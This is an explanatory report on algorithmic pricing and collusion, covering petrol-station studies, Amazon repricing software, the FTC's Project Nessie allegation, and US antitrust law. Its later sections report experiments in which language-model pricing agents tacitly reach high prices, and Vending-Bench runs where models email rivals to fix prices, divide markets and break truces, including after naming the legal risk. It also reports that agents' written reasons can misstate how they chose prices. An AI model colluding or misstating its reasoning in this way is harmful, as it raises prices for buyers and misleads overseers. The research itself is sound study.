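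### Sweden, where researchers knew which stations used software

Researchers disagree about how much evidence exists outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "now substantial", while *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) calls direct evidence on algorithms and collusion "still scarce". Both cite the German study, but the first also counts studies of online retail, where the software and the way firms compete differ from those in petrol retail.

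Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, studies Swedish petrol stations from 2021 to 2023 using detailed data on which algorithm each station used and when, which avoids the main weakness of the German study. Only a handful of stations used AI. After adopting it, they changed prices much more often, but their margins were somewhat lower on average. They charged relatively more during the afternoon peak in demand, which suggests that the software adjusted prices to demand over the day.

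The Swedish Competition Authority's *Summary of Conclusions* (2024) similarly reports no clear sign that prices rose or competition weakened while one chain was testing AI pricing at a few stations. The authority did not rule out a different result if more chains adopted the technology.

The Swedish results don't contradict the German ones. Only one chain was testing AI, so there were probably few, if any, local markets where all the competing stations used it, and margins in Germany did not rise under partial adoption either. The Swedish results are therefore evidence about how a learning program competes with people or simpler software, but they provide almost none about competition between learning programs.

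In Sweden, three of the four major chains use simpler, rule-based algorithms from outside suppliers, according to Friberg. These programs typically follow the market leader's price or keep a set distance from it, within limits that people choose. Friberg found that algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did in markets where a station had only one competitor within a ten-minute drive. Fast responses to price cuts are not evidence that a program has learned to collude, since a programmer can write them into a rule.

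Swedish chains also coordinate their prices openly. Circle K publishes recommended prices on its website and changes them several times a week. Most other major companies follow within about an hour, but St1 waits until midnight. Individual stations then gradually lower their prices to meet local competition, until Circle K's next change realigns them. Over the period the authority studied, the number of local petrol price wars fell from about 15 a year to between 5 and 10, and their typical length fell from about four days to one or two. AI pricing at a few test stations can't explain that decline, and the authority attributes weak price competition partly to the chains following one another closely.

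## Repricing software in online retail

Most field evidence from online retail concerns software that follows rules written by people. A seller on Amazon's marketplace might tell its repricing software to stay one cent below the cheapest rival but never to charge less than $15. AI-driven programs also learn from their earlier pricing decisions, as Clark and Ershov note, but outsiders can rarely confirm that a particular shop uses one. Studies of repricing rules therefore can't show whether programs learn to collude, but they show that simple rules can lower prices at first and raise them later, sometimes when only one seller intends it.

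### Prices fall when sellers adopt the software

Leon Musolff used data from a repricing company to study competition on Amazon in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, published in *Management Science*. Sellers of the same product share a page, and most buyers take the offer Amazon features in the "Buybox", usually one of the cheapest. When a rival undercuts a seller by 1 percent, the seller loses more than half of its Buybox demand.

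Musolff followed offers before and after sellers switched on repricing software, and estimated that these sellers cut their prices by 16.93 percent and that market prices fell by 9.67 percent. In the online appendix, which covers about 27,000 offers, a seller's own price fell by about 7 percent on the first day, which roughly closed the gap between the average offer and the cheapest one. The cheapest price on the page did not change that day, but it was about 9 percent lower after two months. The software thus seems to have matched or slightly undercut the cheapest rival at first, and market prices then fell over several weeks.

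Sellers' share of time in the Buybox also rose, from 26 percent to about 35 percent after two months. It is less clear whether they earned more. Musolff had data on sales and costs for about 4,000 offers. Prices for these offers fell less, and the fall was not statistically significant. Both sales and profits declined. Musolff warns that sellers who report their costs to a repricing company are unusually sophisticated, so the result may not apply to other sellers.

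### One cycle of undercutting and resetting

Undercutting works well against rivals that rarely change their prices. If two sellers undercut each other, their prices quickly fall to the minimum that one of them has set. Repricing companies therefore offer "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow.

In this invented example, sellers A and B offer the same kettle, which costs each of them $12, and take turns changing their prices. A's software charges $1 less than B, but never less than $12. B's software also undercuts by $1, but if that would take its price below $18, it raises the price to $24 instead. One buyer arrives each turn and chooses the cheaper kettle.

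| Turn | A's price | B's price | Buyer pays | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17 | $24 (reset) | $17 | A |
| 2 | $23 | $24 | $23 | A |
| 3 | $23 | $22 | $22 | B |
| 4 | $21 | $22 | $21 | A |
| 5 | $21 | $20 | $20 | B |
| 6 | $19 | $20 | $19 | A |
| 7 | $19 | $18 | $18 | B |
| 8 | $17 | $18 | $17 | A |

In turn 9, B would have to charge $16 to undercut A, so its software returns to $24 and the cycle repeats. Buyers pay $19.63 on average. Over the eight turns, A earns $37 and B earns $24. If B had kept undercutting A instead of returning to $24, both sellers would soon have charged $12 and earned nothing.

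A's price rises to $23 because its software is set to stay $1 below B, even if A's owner neither wants higher prices nor knows about B's rule. The two sellers therefore don't need matching instructions, since one can use an ordinary undercutting rule as long as the other chooses resetting.

The cycle also depends on A's software, which can only undercut and so follows B's price back up. If A could stay at $17 while B jumped to $24, A would make every sale and earn $40 over eight turns instead of $37. Resetting software can hold a fixed price, because its owner can set the upper and lower limits to the same value. Two sellers with resetting software could therefore each exploit the other's resets, and Musolff proves that their prices end up at cost if the undercutting steps are small.

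A reset costs least when few people are shopping. In a typical daily cycle in Musolff's data, the price jumps between 2 and 5 a.m. Chicago time and falls sharply when the day begins. The repricing company Informed offered a "Smart Price Reset" that raised prices during the hours with the fewest past sales, "in order to help drive prices up". SellerSnap offered a "Yo-Yo" rule, which a seller could set to charge the maximum price for 20 minutes every three hours. SellerSnap also advertised an "AI Repricer", but Musolff concludes that its strategies in practice amounted to undercutting or perhaps price matching. Such a label is therefore poor evidence that a program learned its strategy.

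### How well resetting works

In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent after a seller adopted resetting. The seller's own highest daily price rose by about 13 percent at once. Competitors' highest prices barely changed in the first month, but were about 3 percent higher after 60 days and 8 percent higher after 90.

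This delay would be surprising if competitors' software simply followed each reset, because that would take only minutes or hours. Some competitors may have adopted repricing software or changed their settings in the meantime. Sellers may also have chosen resetting in markets where prices were about to rise for other reasons, although prices showed no clear upward trend in the three months before sellers adopted it.

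When Musolff included more crowded markets, the effects on competitors and market prices were weaker and less clear. Many sellers in such markets don't use repricing software, so they don't follow a reset. Even if they all used it, two or more undercutting programs would stop the cycle, because they would keep undercutting each other while the resetting seller waited at a high price.

Price cycles were still rare. Musolff counted a price path as cycling only if it contained at least four cycles in a row, each normally with seven or more steps. This strict definition misses some real cycles. Under it, exactly one offer on a product was cycling 1.49 percent of the time. When at least one offer was cycling, the chance that two were was 35 percent, far higher than if the method had detected only random noise.

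A market with few price cycles may still lack strong competition. The tools also let sellers match a rival's price exactly, and Musolff points out that two sellers who both do this may quickly reach the monopoly price and stay there. Without reliable cost data, a researcher would find it hard to tell such stable prices from competitive ones.

### What happens if resetting spreads

In Musolff's model, sellers choose a type of software and its settings, then leave it to change prices. When an undercutting seller competes with a resetting seller, the average price over their cycle equals the monopoly price if profit falls equally fast as the price moves above or below that level. Prices are then above the monopoly level about half the time. When two undercutting sellers or two resetting sellers compete, the price falls to cost.

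The average across the whole marketplace therefore depends on the mix of software. If γ is the share of repricing sellers that only undercut, and sellers meet at random in pairs, a mixed pair forms with probability 2γ(1 − γ). The average price is

cost + 2γ(1 − γ) × (monopoly price − cost).

If 80 percent of sellers undercut and 20 percent reset, the average price is 32 percent of the way from cost to the monopoly price. It can never be more than halfway, because at most half of the pairs can be mixed, with one seller of each type. The monopoly price is thus predicted for mixed pairs, not for the marketplace as a whole.

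In the model, prices can fall below their original level before they rise. Undercutting software spreads first because it is cheaper and most rivals still keep their prices fixed. As more sellers undercut, they compete with each other more often, and resetting becomes more attractive. The price cuts that Musolff measured after adoption may therefore reflect an early stage of this process. Musolff concludes that cycling and prices could rise significantly if the available tools stay the same, but a new tool or a change in Amazon's rules could change this.

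### Retailers that update prices at different speeds

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that prices can also rise without resets or collusion if one retailer can change its prices faster than another. The figures below come from the paper's October 2021 draft.

They collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine from Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019, about 3.6 million prices in total. They refer to the retailers only as A to E. Each retailer kept to a regular schedule, and the faster ones generally charged less for the same products:

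| Retailer | When it could change prices | Average price compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | several times an hour | – |
| B | several times an hour | 7% higher |
| C | daily, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| D | weekly, just after midnight on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | weekly, just after midnight on Sunday | 33% higher |

The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In weeks when D changed a product's price, A made 0.8 more price changes for that product over the next three days than in other weeks, and B made 0.3 more. Brown and MacKay consider this consistent with software that monitors rivals' prices.

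Repricing speed affects prices because the slower retailer can anticipate its rival's response. In the earlier example, two sellers without costs each sell 10 − 2p + r units, where p is the seller's own price and r is its rival's, and each earns 22.2 at the competitive price of 3.33. If one seller instead sets its price for a week and the other immediately chooses its best reply, the slow seller knows that its rival's price will move in the same direction as its own. It therefore does best by charging 3.57, and the fast seller replies with 3.39. Both earn more than at the competitive price, with 22.3 for the slow seller and 23.0 for the fast one.

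Even without an agreement, each firm therefore has a reason to choose a different pricing speed from its rival's. In this model, prices rise even if only one firm has faster software. At the German petrol stations, margins did not rise where only some competitors had adopted pricing software, so differences in speed alone can't easily explain the German result.

### High prices from simple linear rules

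Prices can rise further if both sellers use rules that depend on the other's price. Suppose each seller's software charges 2 plus half of the rival's price. Both prices settle at 4, and each seller earns 24. If one seller cuts its price to 3.50, the rival's software lowers its own price to 3.75, and the first seller earns only 23.6. It would have earned 24.5 if the rival had stayed at 4. Neither seller can gain by choosing a different rule, because 4 is its most profitable price given how the other's software reacts.

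Brown and MacKay call such outcomes competitive because their model excludes strategies that reward cooperation and punish deviations. The rules don't depend on past prices, and neither seller starts a price war. But an automatic price cut still deters undercutting much as a threat would, so the distinction from tacit collusion is slight. The deterrent is credible because a firm changes its rule less often than its software changes prices.

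Brown and MacKay estimated the effect of pricing technology at the five retailers by fitting a model to the retailers' average prices and market shares, then simulating a market in which all five set prices at the same time. Compared with that simulated market, algorithmic competition raised average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent, and reduced consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay, by 4 percent. These figures come from a model because nobody observed the same market without the software. They also depend on the model's explanation of why slower retailers charge more. Those retailers may instead have higher costs, or customers who are less likely to compare prices.

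*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that antitrust law is of little help if buyers pay more without any collusion, and it proposes regulating when and how firms set prices instead.

### The allegation about Amazon's Project Nessie

A firm that knows its rivals' software will follow its prices can raise them deliberately. In the linear example, a seller whose rival copies its every price sells 10 − p units at price p and earns most at the monopoly price of 5. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 17 states allege that Amazon exploited this behaviour with an algorithm called Project Nessie, as part of a wider case about online retail that they filed in 2023.

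According to the complaint, Amazon began testing the algorithm in 2010 to see whether other online shops tracked its prices (Insurance Journal, 2023). Nessie identified products for which Amazon expected other shops to follow a price increase, raised those prices, and kept them high once the others had followed, according to the passage quoted in GeekWire's *FTC vs Amazon filing reveals more claims about Jeff Bezos alleged role*. The FTC says that Nessie took more than a billion dollars from Americans between 2014 and 2019 (Courthouse News). The complaint also cites Amazon's estimate that Nessie increased its profits by $334 million in 2018 (ABC 17 News, *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*).

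Amazon denies the allegation. Its spokesperson Tim Doyle told reporters that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool and that Amazon had stopped using it several years earlier. Doyle said the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. The FTC alleges that Amazon repeatedly switched Nessie off and on, and argues in its complaint that Amazon could do so again.

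The FTC also alleges in its complaint that a separate Amazon algorithm, which matched other shops' discounts, discouraged rivals from discounting because they knew Amazon would respond. Amazon replies that matching low prices can't lead to higher ones and that "the FTC has it backwards", according to GeekWire's *FTC targets alleged secret Amazon pricing algorithm Project Nessie in antitrust complaint*. Economic theory allows for both effects, because matching passes a discount on to more buyers but also discourages rivals from offering one.

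A judge will hear the FTC's antitrust case against Amazon without a jury from 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* and an earlier MLex report. In October 2026 Amazon asked the court to remove the Nessie claim from the case (Riley 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). In late November the two sides were still opposing each other's attempts to narrow the trial (Koenig 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). A separate lawsuit has already failed, and Law360 reports that the federal judge found nothing "unconscionable" about a project that matched rivals' price increases.

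### When pricing software lowers advertising costs

Sellers on Amazon also compete for advertising space, and software that weakens this competition can benefit buyers. Zhao and Berman (2025) study pricing and advertising together in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Berman's business school, their data cover nearly 2,400 product searches repeated on Amazon, more than 2 million products and over a million daily prices. They estimate that around a third of sellers use pricing algorithms.

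In auctions for prominent places in the search results, sellers often bid too much. Zhao and Berman's research suggests that algorithms learn to avoid this and that their bids fall together. Suppose a seller's advertising cost falls from $3 to $1 per sale. The seller can lower its price by $1 and still earn $1 more on each sale. Amazon loses advertising income, but lower prices increase sales, and the extra commission more than makes up for the loss.

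Whether buyers benefit depends on how they shop. Prices fell in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few products. Where shoppers compared many products, algorithms made prices higher than they would otherwise have been. Berman gives toothpaste and toilet paper as examples of products for which advertising matters more, and electronics as an example of products that people compare more carefully.

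Musolff found that repricing rules lowered prices by making sellers compete harder for the Buybox. In Zhao and Berman's study, prices are lower because sellers compete less for advertising and pass on some of the savings. They attribute the lower bids to learning, but an observer who sees only Amazon's search results and prices can't tell whether a particular seller's program learned its strategy or follows a rule.

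## Language models as pricing agents

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set prices without learning a market from scratch. A seller describes the task in ordinary language and supplies recent sales figures, and the model replies with a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing.

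Fish and colleagues ran the first experiments on collusion between language models. Two sellers using GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices change every hour. Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands of periods, so the objection that collusion would take too long to matter largely doesn't apply to language models. Later experiments found the same tendency in other models, but its strength varies with the model, the wording of the instructions and the information the model receives.

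### Two sellers using GPT-4

The experiment used the standard logit market with two sellers. The researchers first tested each of five language models as a monopolist, because we can learn little about competition from a model that can't price well alone. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs.

In each period, an agent received its goal, its cost per unit, a price above which nobody would buy, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. It also received two short files, "plans" and "insights", that it had written one period earlier. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so these files served as its memory. When the researchers erased them in a monopoly test, the agent found the right price in only 6 of 12 runs, compared with all 12 when it kept the files. The agents didn't know the demand formula or that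 their rival was a program, and they couldn't send messages.

Both sellers had instructions to maximise profit in the long run and explore different strategies. The researchers compared two endings to these instructions:

- The first, P1, repeated the goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The second, P2, encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

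The experiment included 21 markets for each prompt, with prices measured over the last 50 periods. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With P2, the average price was 1.69, and the reported profits imply a profit gain of about 55 percent. With P1, prices were considerably higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

Agents with the P1 prompt answered yes in all 20 trials when the researchers asked whether charging less than a competitor typically sells more. P2 therefore gave the agents no new information about demand, but mentioning this fact in the instructions seems to have made undercutting more prominent.

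The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to predict. In another test, Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. In theory, less patient sellers should find collusion harder, but the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) got the expected effect with a blunter instruction. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, they used prompts to set how far ahead agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 should look. Two patient agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price, while two short-sighted ones charged roughly the competitive price.

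A shop owner who asks a language model whether it would collude may get a misleading answer. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT this in October 2024, it replied that it would not help and that price-fixing was illegal in many places. But in their experiments, the same family of models had raised prices for owners who never asked for collusion.

### Written concern about price wars

The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Nearly all of these were about avoiding one, and about 60 percent came from agents with the P1 prompt. To test whether sentences about avoiding price wars affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with one such sentence, and asked the agent for a new price. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average than those in the original runs.

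The researchers also erased the agent's insights, and this could have affected the price. But when they again erased the insights and inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. Erasing the insights can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. The inserted text changed prices, although a change of 4 cents is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Each test covered only one decision, so the effect might grow if the agent carried the concern from period to period.

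The researchers also measured how the agents responded to each other's prices in ordinary play. With P1, a seller lowered its price by about 1 cent on average after its rival cut by 10 cents, and the response faded over several periods. With P2, the response was only about 0.2 cents. The pattern resembles a reward-punishment scheme, but it is too weak to deter a large price cut. A seller that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for a single period gains 0.074. If its rival responds at the average P1 rate, the seller later loses only about 0.026, so the cut is profitable. A sudden deep cut might provoke a stronger response than the small changes of ordinary play. Without evidence of that, the case for punishment is weaker than in the Q-learning experiment by Calvano and colleagues, who tested forced price cuts directly.

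### Newer and smaller models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 test with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The average price was 1.79, but the average profit gain was only about 43 percent. Two sellers that both always charged 1.79 would have a profit gain of almost 90 percent, so some of the prices must have been too high to be profitable or poorly matched with the rival's. The median run had a profit gain of about 60 percent. More capable models evidently do not simply learn to compete, but this test is not evidence that they collude better than GPT-4.

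In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the original experiment with the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With P1, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent of runs ended above the monopoly price. With P2, the average price was below the competitive level. The experiment therefore reproduced the difference between the two prompts in another company's model, but not the finding that both prompts raise prices.

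Pricing agents can reach high prices even when they run on a small model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion between copies of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. The agents started within 5 cents of the competitive price and had no file in which to write plans.

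### Four sellers using four companies' models

Two copies of one model may coordinate easily because they tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, but competing shops could well use different models. Jun Yeong Lee tested this case in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (October 2026) with models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek.

Each market had four sellers, which lowers the competitive price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. The agents used a shortened version of P1, saw the last 20 periods, and carried forward a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. They couldn't communicate with each other. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each one 20 times for 200 periods, and measured the last 50 periods of each run. A run counted as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

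| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
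| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of the GPT sellers' 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left the market. This, rather than competition, kept the sellers' profits low. Buyers were worse off on average than under a monopoly.

Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcome depended on which models competed. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both changed their prices often during the first 30 periods and rarely afterwards, so the market tended to stay near the prices it had reached by then. Markets with Gemini sellers started at higher prices and usually settled at higher ones. When Claude was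 paired with DeepSeek, which undercut more persistently, prices fell further before they settled. GPT kept adjusting towards its rivals' prices, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling.

The identical opening prices also suggest how copies of one model can coordinate without messages, since four Gemini sellers set the same price before any of them has made a sale. That price may be a bad one for the sellers. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every seller stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half of the competitive profit.

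### Why the price leader earned less

When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller would earn about 0.167 per period and each DeepSeek seller about 0.197, because the cheaper sellers attract more buyers. These profits are roughly two to two and a half times the competitive profit of 0.08. Gemini's higher price helps keep prices in the market high, which benefits DeepSeek but loses Gemini some sales.

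A Gemini seller could raise its profit to about 0.187 by matching DeepSeek's price, but it seldom did. After the first 30 periods, Gemini lowered its price only 22 percent of the time when a rival newly undercut it, so the gap could last for the rest of the run. Across the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee compares this with older theories of price leadership, in which one firm holds up the price and others sell more by charging slightly less.

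The weak response to undercutting also raises doubts about whether punishment sustained these prices. If three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50. Late in a run, Claude responded to only 18 percent of undercuts, an even lower rate than Gemini's. Many of the undercuts may have been only a cent or two, so the agents might still have reacted to a drop of 50 cents. But the high prices could also have lasted because the agents had stopped experimenting, as in some of the simulations without punishment.

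Lee used each provider's cheapest model and set reasoning to the lowest available level. The GPT model was GPT-5 nano, so its aimless drift is weak evidence about GPT-5.2, which earned supracompetitive profits in the test by Fish and colleagues. The evidence on mixing is also less certain than it may appear from the table. Once Lee corrected for making seven comparisons, none of the mixed markets differed significantly from the corresponding single-model markets in the main statistical test. The ranking of the four companies' models may change with their next releases.

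### What an agent can see

Keppo and colleagues also studied unlike sellers, but varied their goals and information. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers using DeepSeek-R1 models | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
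| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed, so unequal ability did not prevent collusion. Replacing one of the two sellers with a Q-learning program mostly prevented it, with prices only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. The number of sellers that can collude varies between studies. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports prices above the competitive level with five GPT-4 firms, though in only three runs and in a market where firms chose quantities and investments instead of prices.

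Information about rivals also mattered in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of using a language model when the cheaper seller serves the whole market. In the first, which follows the design by Fish and colleagues, the model sees every past price and sets a new one each period. Two such agents kept prices high. In the second, the model receives a summary of its own results every 25 periods and returns a list of prices with a probability for each. An ordinary program then draws prices from the list. Two of these agents soon approached the competitive price.

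The researchers altered one feature at a time in the logit market to find out which change mattered. Prices stayed high when the model returned probabilities instead of a single price. They fell most when the researchers hid the rival's price or replaced the detailed history with a summary. The size of these effects is uncertain because runs varied widely and each version had only five.

A firm might choose the second design for reasons unrelated to competition law. It is cheaper because it needs far fewer requests to the language model. It also did well against slower learning algorithms such as Exp3, taking 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting them. The first design was easier to exploit. Against one fast algorithm that could see its prices, it received 29 percent of the combined profit over 300 periods because the rival priced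 just below it. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped charging a high price, and both sellers' prices fell.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Agents based on language models usually write down reasons for their prices, but these reasons do not reliably show whether the agents are colluding, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at the price. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek agents described their final price as tacit collusion both in runs that ended well above the competitive price and in runs that ended close to it. The Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 wrote that they had reached a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had a reason to leave, although any of them could have earned far more by charging less.

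Even when agents' stated reasons closely match their prices, both may have a common cause. Bichler and colleagues found that 96 to 99 percent of the agents' notes discussed the rival when the agents saw detailed histories that included the rival's prices, compared with 3 to 6 percent when they saw only summaries without those prices. Prices were also higher when the agents saw the detailed histories. The difference in information could have changed both the notes and the prices without either causing the other.

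The tests in which Fish and colleagues inserted sentences avoid this problem because they changed only the agent's files and kept the market history the same. They establish that a written plan can influence the next price, but not that the reasons an agent gives for a price are the ones that produced it. Plans that rarely mention price wars aren't reassuring either, because prices were high throughout the original experiment even though fewer than 0.3 percent of the sentences in the plans mentioned them.

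### Dividing a market, and telling agents not to

Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied two firms that each chose how much of two products to make. Each firm could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. If the cost difference is modest, competing firms will each supply both products. Lin and colleagues report that the agents, based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, instead came to divide the market. Each withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, without exchanging messages.

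Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) used a similar market in *Institutional AI* to test whether rules could prevent collusion. They paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and each other, with 90 runs in each of three conditions: no rules, a prompt that prohibited collusion, and an external system that monitored and penalised the firms. The median severity score for collusion was 3.5 without rules, 3.0 with the prohibition and 2.0 with enforcement. The prohibition's effects were small and inconsistent.

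The enforcement system acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. So the agents kept behaving in ways that triggered penalties, but the overall level of collusion was lower.

Prohibitions worked somewhat better in two studies of price competition. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices without eliminating supracompetitive pricing. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that priced at random lowered them further. Keppo and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini also responded to a prompt against collusion. The studies used different models and wording, so they don't show how well prohibitions work in general. A ban may also be harder to apply to market division, since an agent can withdraw from a product simply because its rival makes it more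 cheaply.

### Vending machines whose operators could send messages

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, lets language models run competing vending machines in a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. The models are newer than most of those in the pricing experiments, but they can email each other. When they use email to agree on prices, the collusion is explicit, so these tests provide little evidence about tacit collusion.

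Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Its successor, Opus 4.8, still fixed prices, though less often, and also agreed with rivals to divide the market. In one run, quoted in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, its output included the question of whether this was "something I'd get reported for", followed by a note that the simulation allowed such messages. The model may behave differently in a real shop than in a simulation that seems to permit price-fixing.

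Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference this large would arise about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails about coordination was more than twice as high.

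The agreements often failed. In a test from summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran vending machines on the same simulated street in San Francisco and wrote to each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements.

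The instructions in these simulations may also have encouraged ruthless behaviour. *Andon Labs*, an unofficial online summary of the company's work, quotes a prompt from a test of Claude Mythos Preview that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. The sellers in the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues faced no such threat and could not propose a deal, yet they reached high prices.

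## United States law on shared pricing software

American antitrust law forbids rival sellers from agreeing on prices, but it lets them charge high prices and watch one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade", which courts read as requiring an agreement. Two sellers whose programs separately learn to keep prices high have not made an agreement, so the main American lawsuits over pricing algorithms concern rivals that rent the same supplier's software, which might give them a way to agree without talking to each other.

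### Agreement and parallel conduct

In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, said that firms agree when they make a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Lawyers call the agreement tacit if the firms make that commitment without signing or saying anything. For economists, tacit collusion requires only that each seller reacts to the others' prices.

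Prices often move together without an agreement. Two petrol stations may both charge more because crude oil costs more, or one may watch the other and follow. Courts call the second case conscious parallelism. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Circuit Judge Carlos Bea (2025) confirms that conscious parallelism doesn't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even when firms deliberately respond to what they see their competitors do.

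A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement must show more than parallel prices. The additional facts are known as plus factors. The Third Circuit looks in particular for a motive to conspire, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The court acknowledges that the first two factors may prove little in a market with few sellers, because a seller may keep its price high simply because it expects rivals to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices.

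A plaintiff would struggle to find plus factors if separate programs had learned to collude. In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, each program kept its price high because that raised its own profit, and the owners of such programs would not need to discuss prices. Even an owner who knew that such programs tend to reach high prices would not have agreed to anything with a rival. A seller also makes no agreement when it raises its price because it expects rivals' software to follow, as the FTC alleges Amazon did with Project Nessie.

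When competitors use the same supplier, lawyers picture the arrangement as a wheel, with the supplier as the hub and its customers as the spokes. A contract between the supplier and one customer is not an agreement between competitors, so a plaintiff alleging a price-fixing conspiracy must also show a "rim", an agreement that connects the customers to each other. Competitors who agree to fix prices break the law whatever the effect on the market. For most other agreements that restrain trade, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

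Both appeals court decisions about hotels came before the plaintiffs had obtained evidence from the defendants. At that stage, a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they make a violation plausible, so neither decision establishes how the hotels' software works.

### The Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson*, hotel guests sued several operators on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, a company that licenses pricing software to hotels. Cendyn's main program, GuestRev, uses a hotel's own prices and occupancy to recommend room prices at least once a day. Another tool adds competitors' public prices. A hotel could put GuestRev on "autopilot", and only staff with special permission could override its recommendations. Cendyn advertised that customers accepted them 90 percent of the time.

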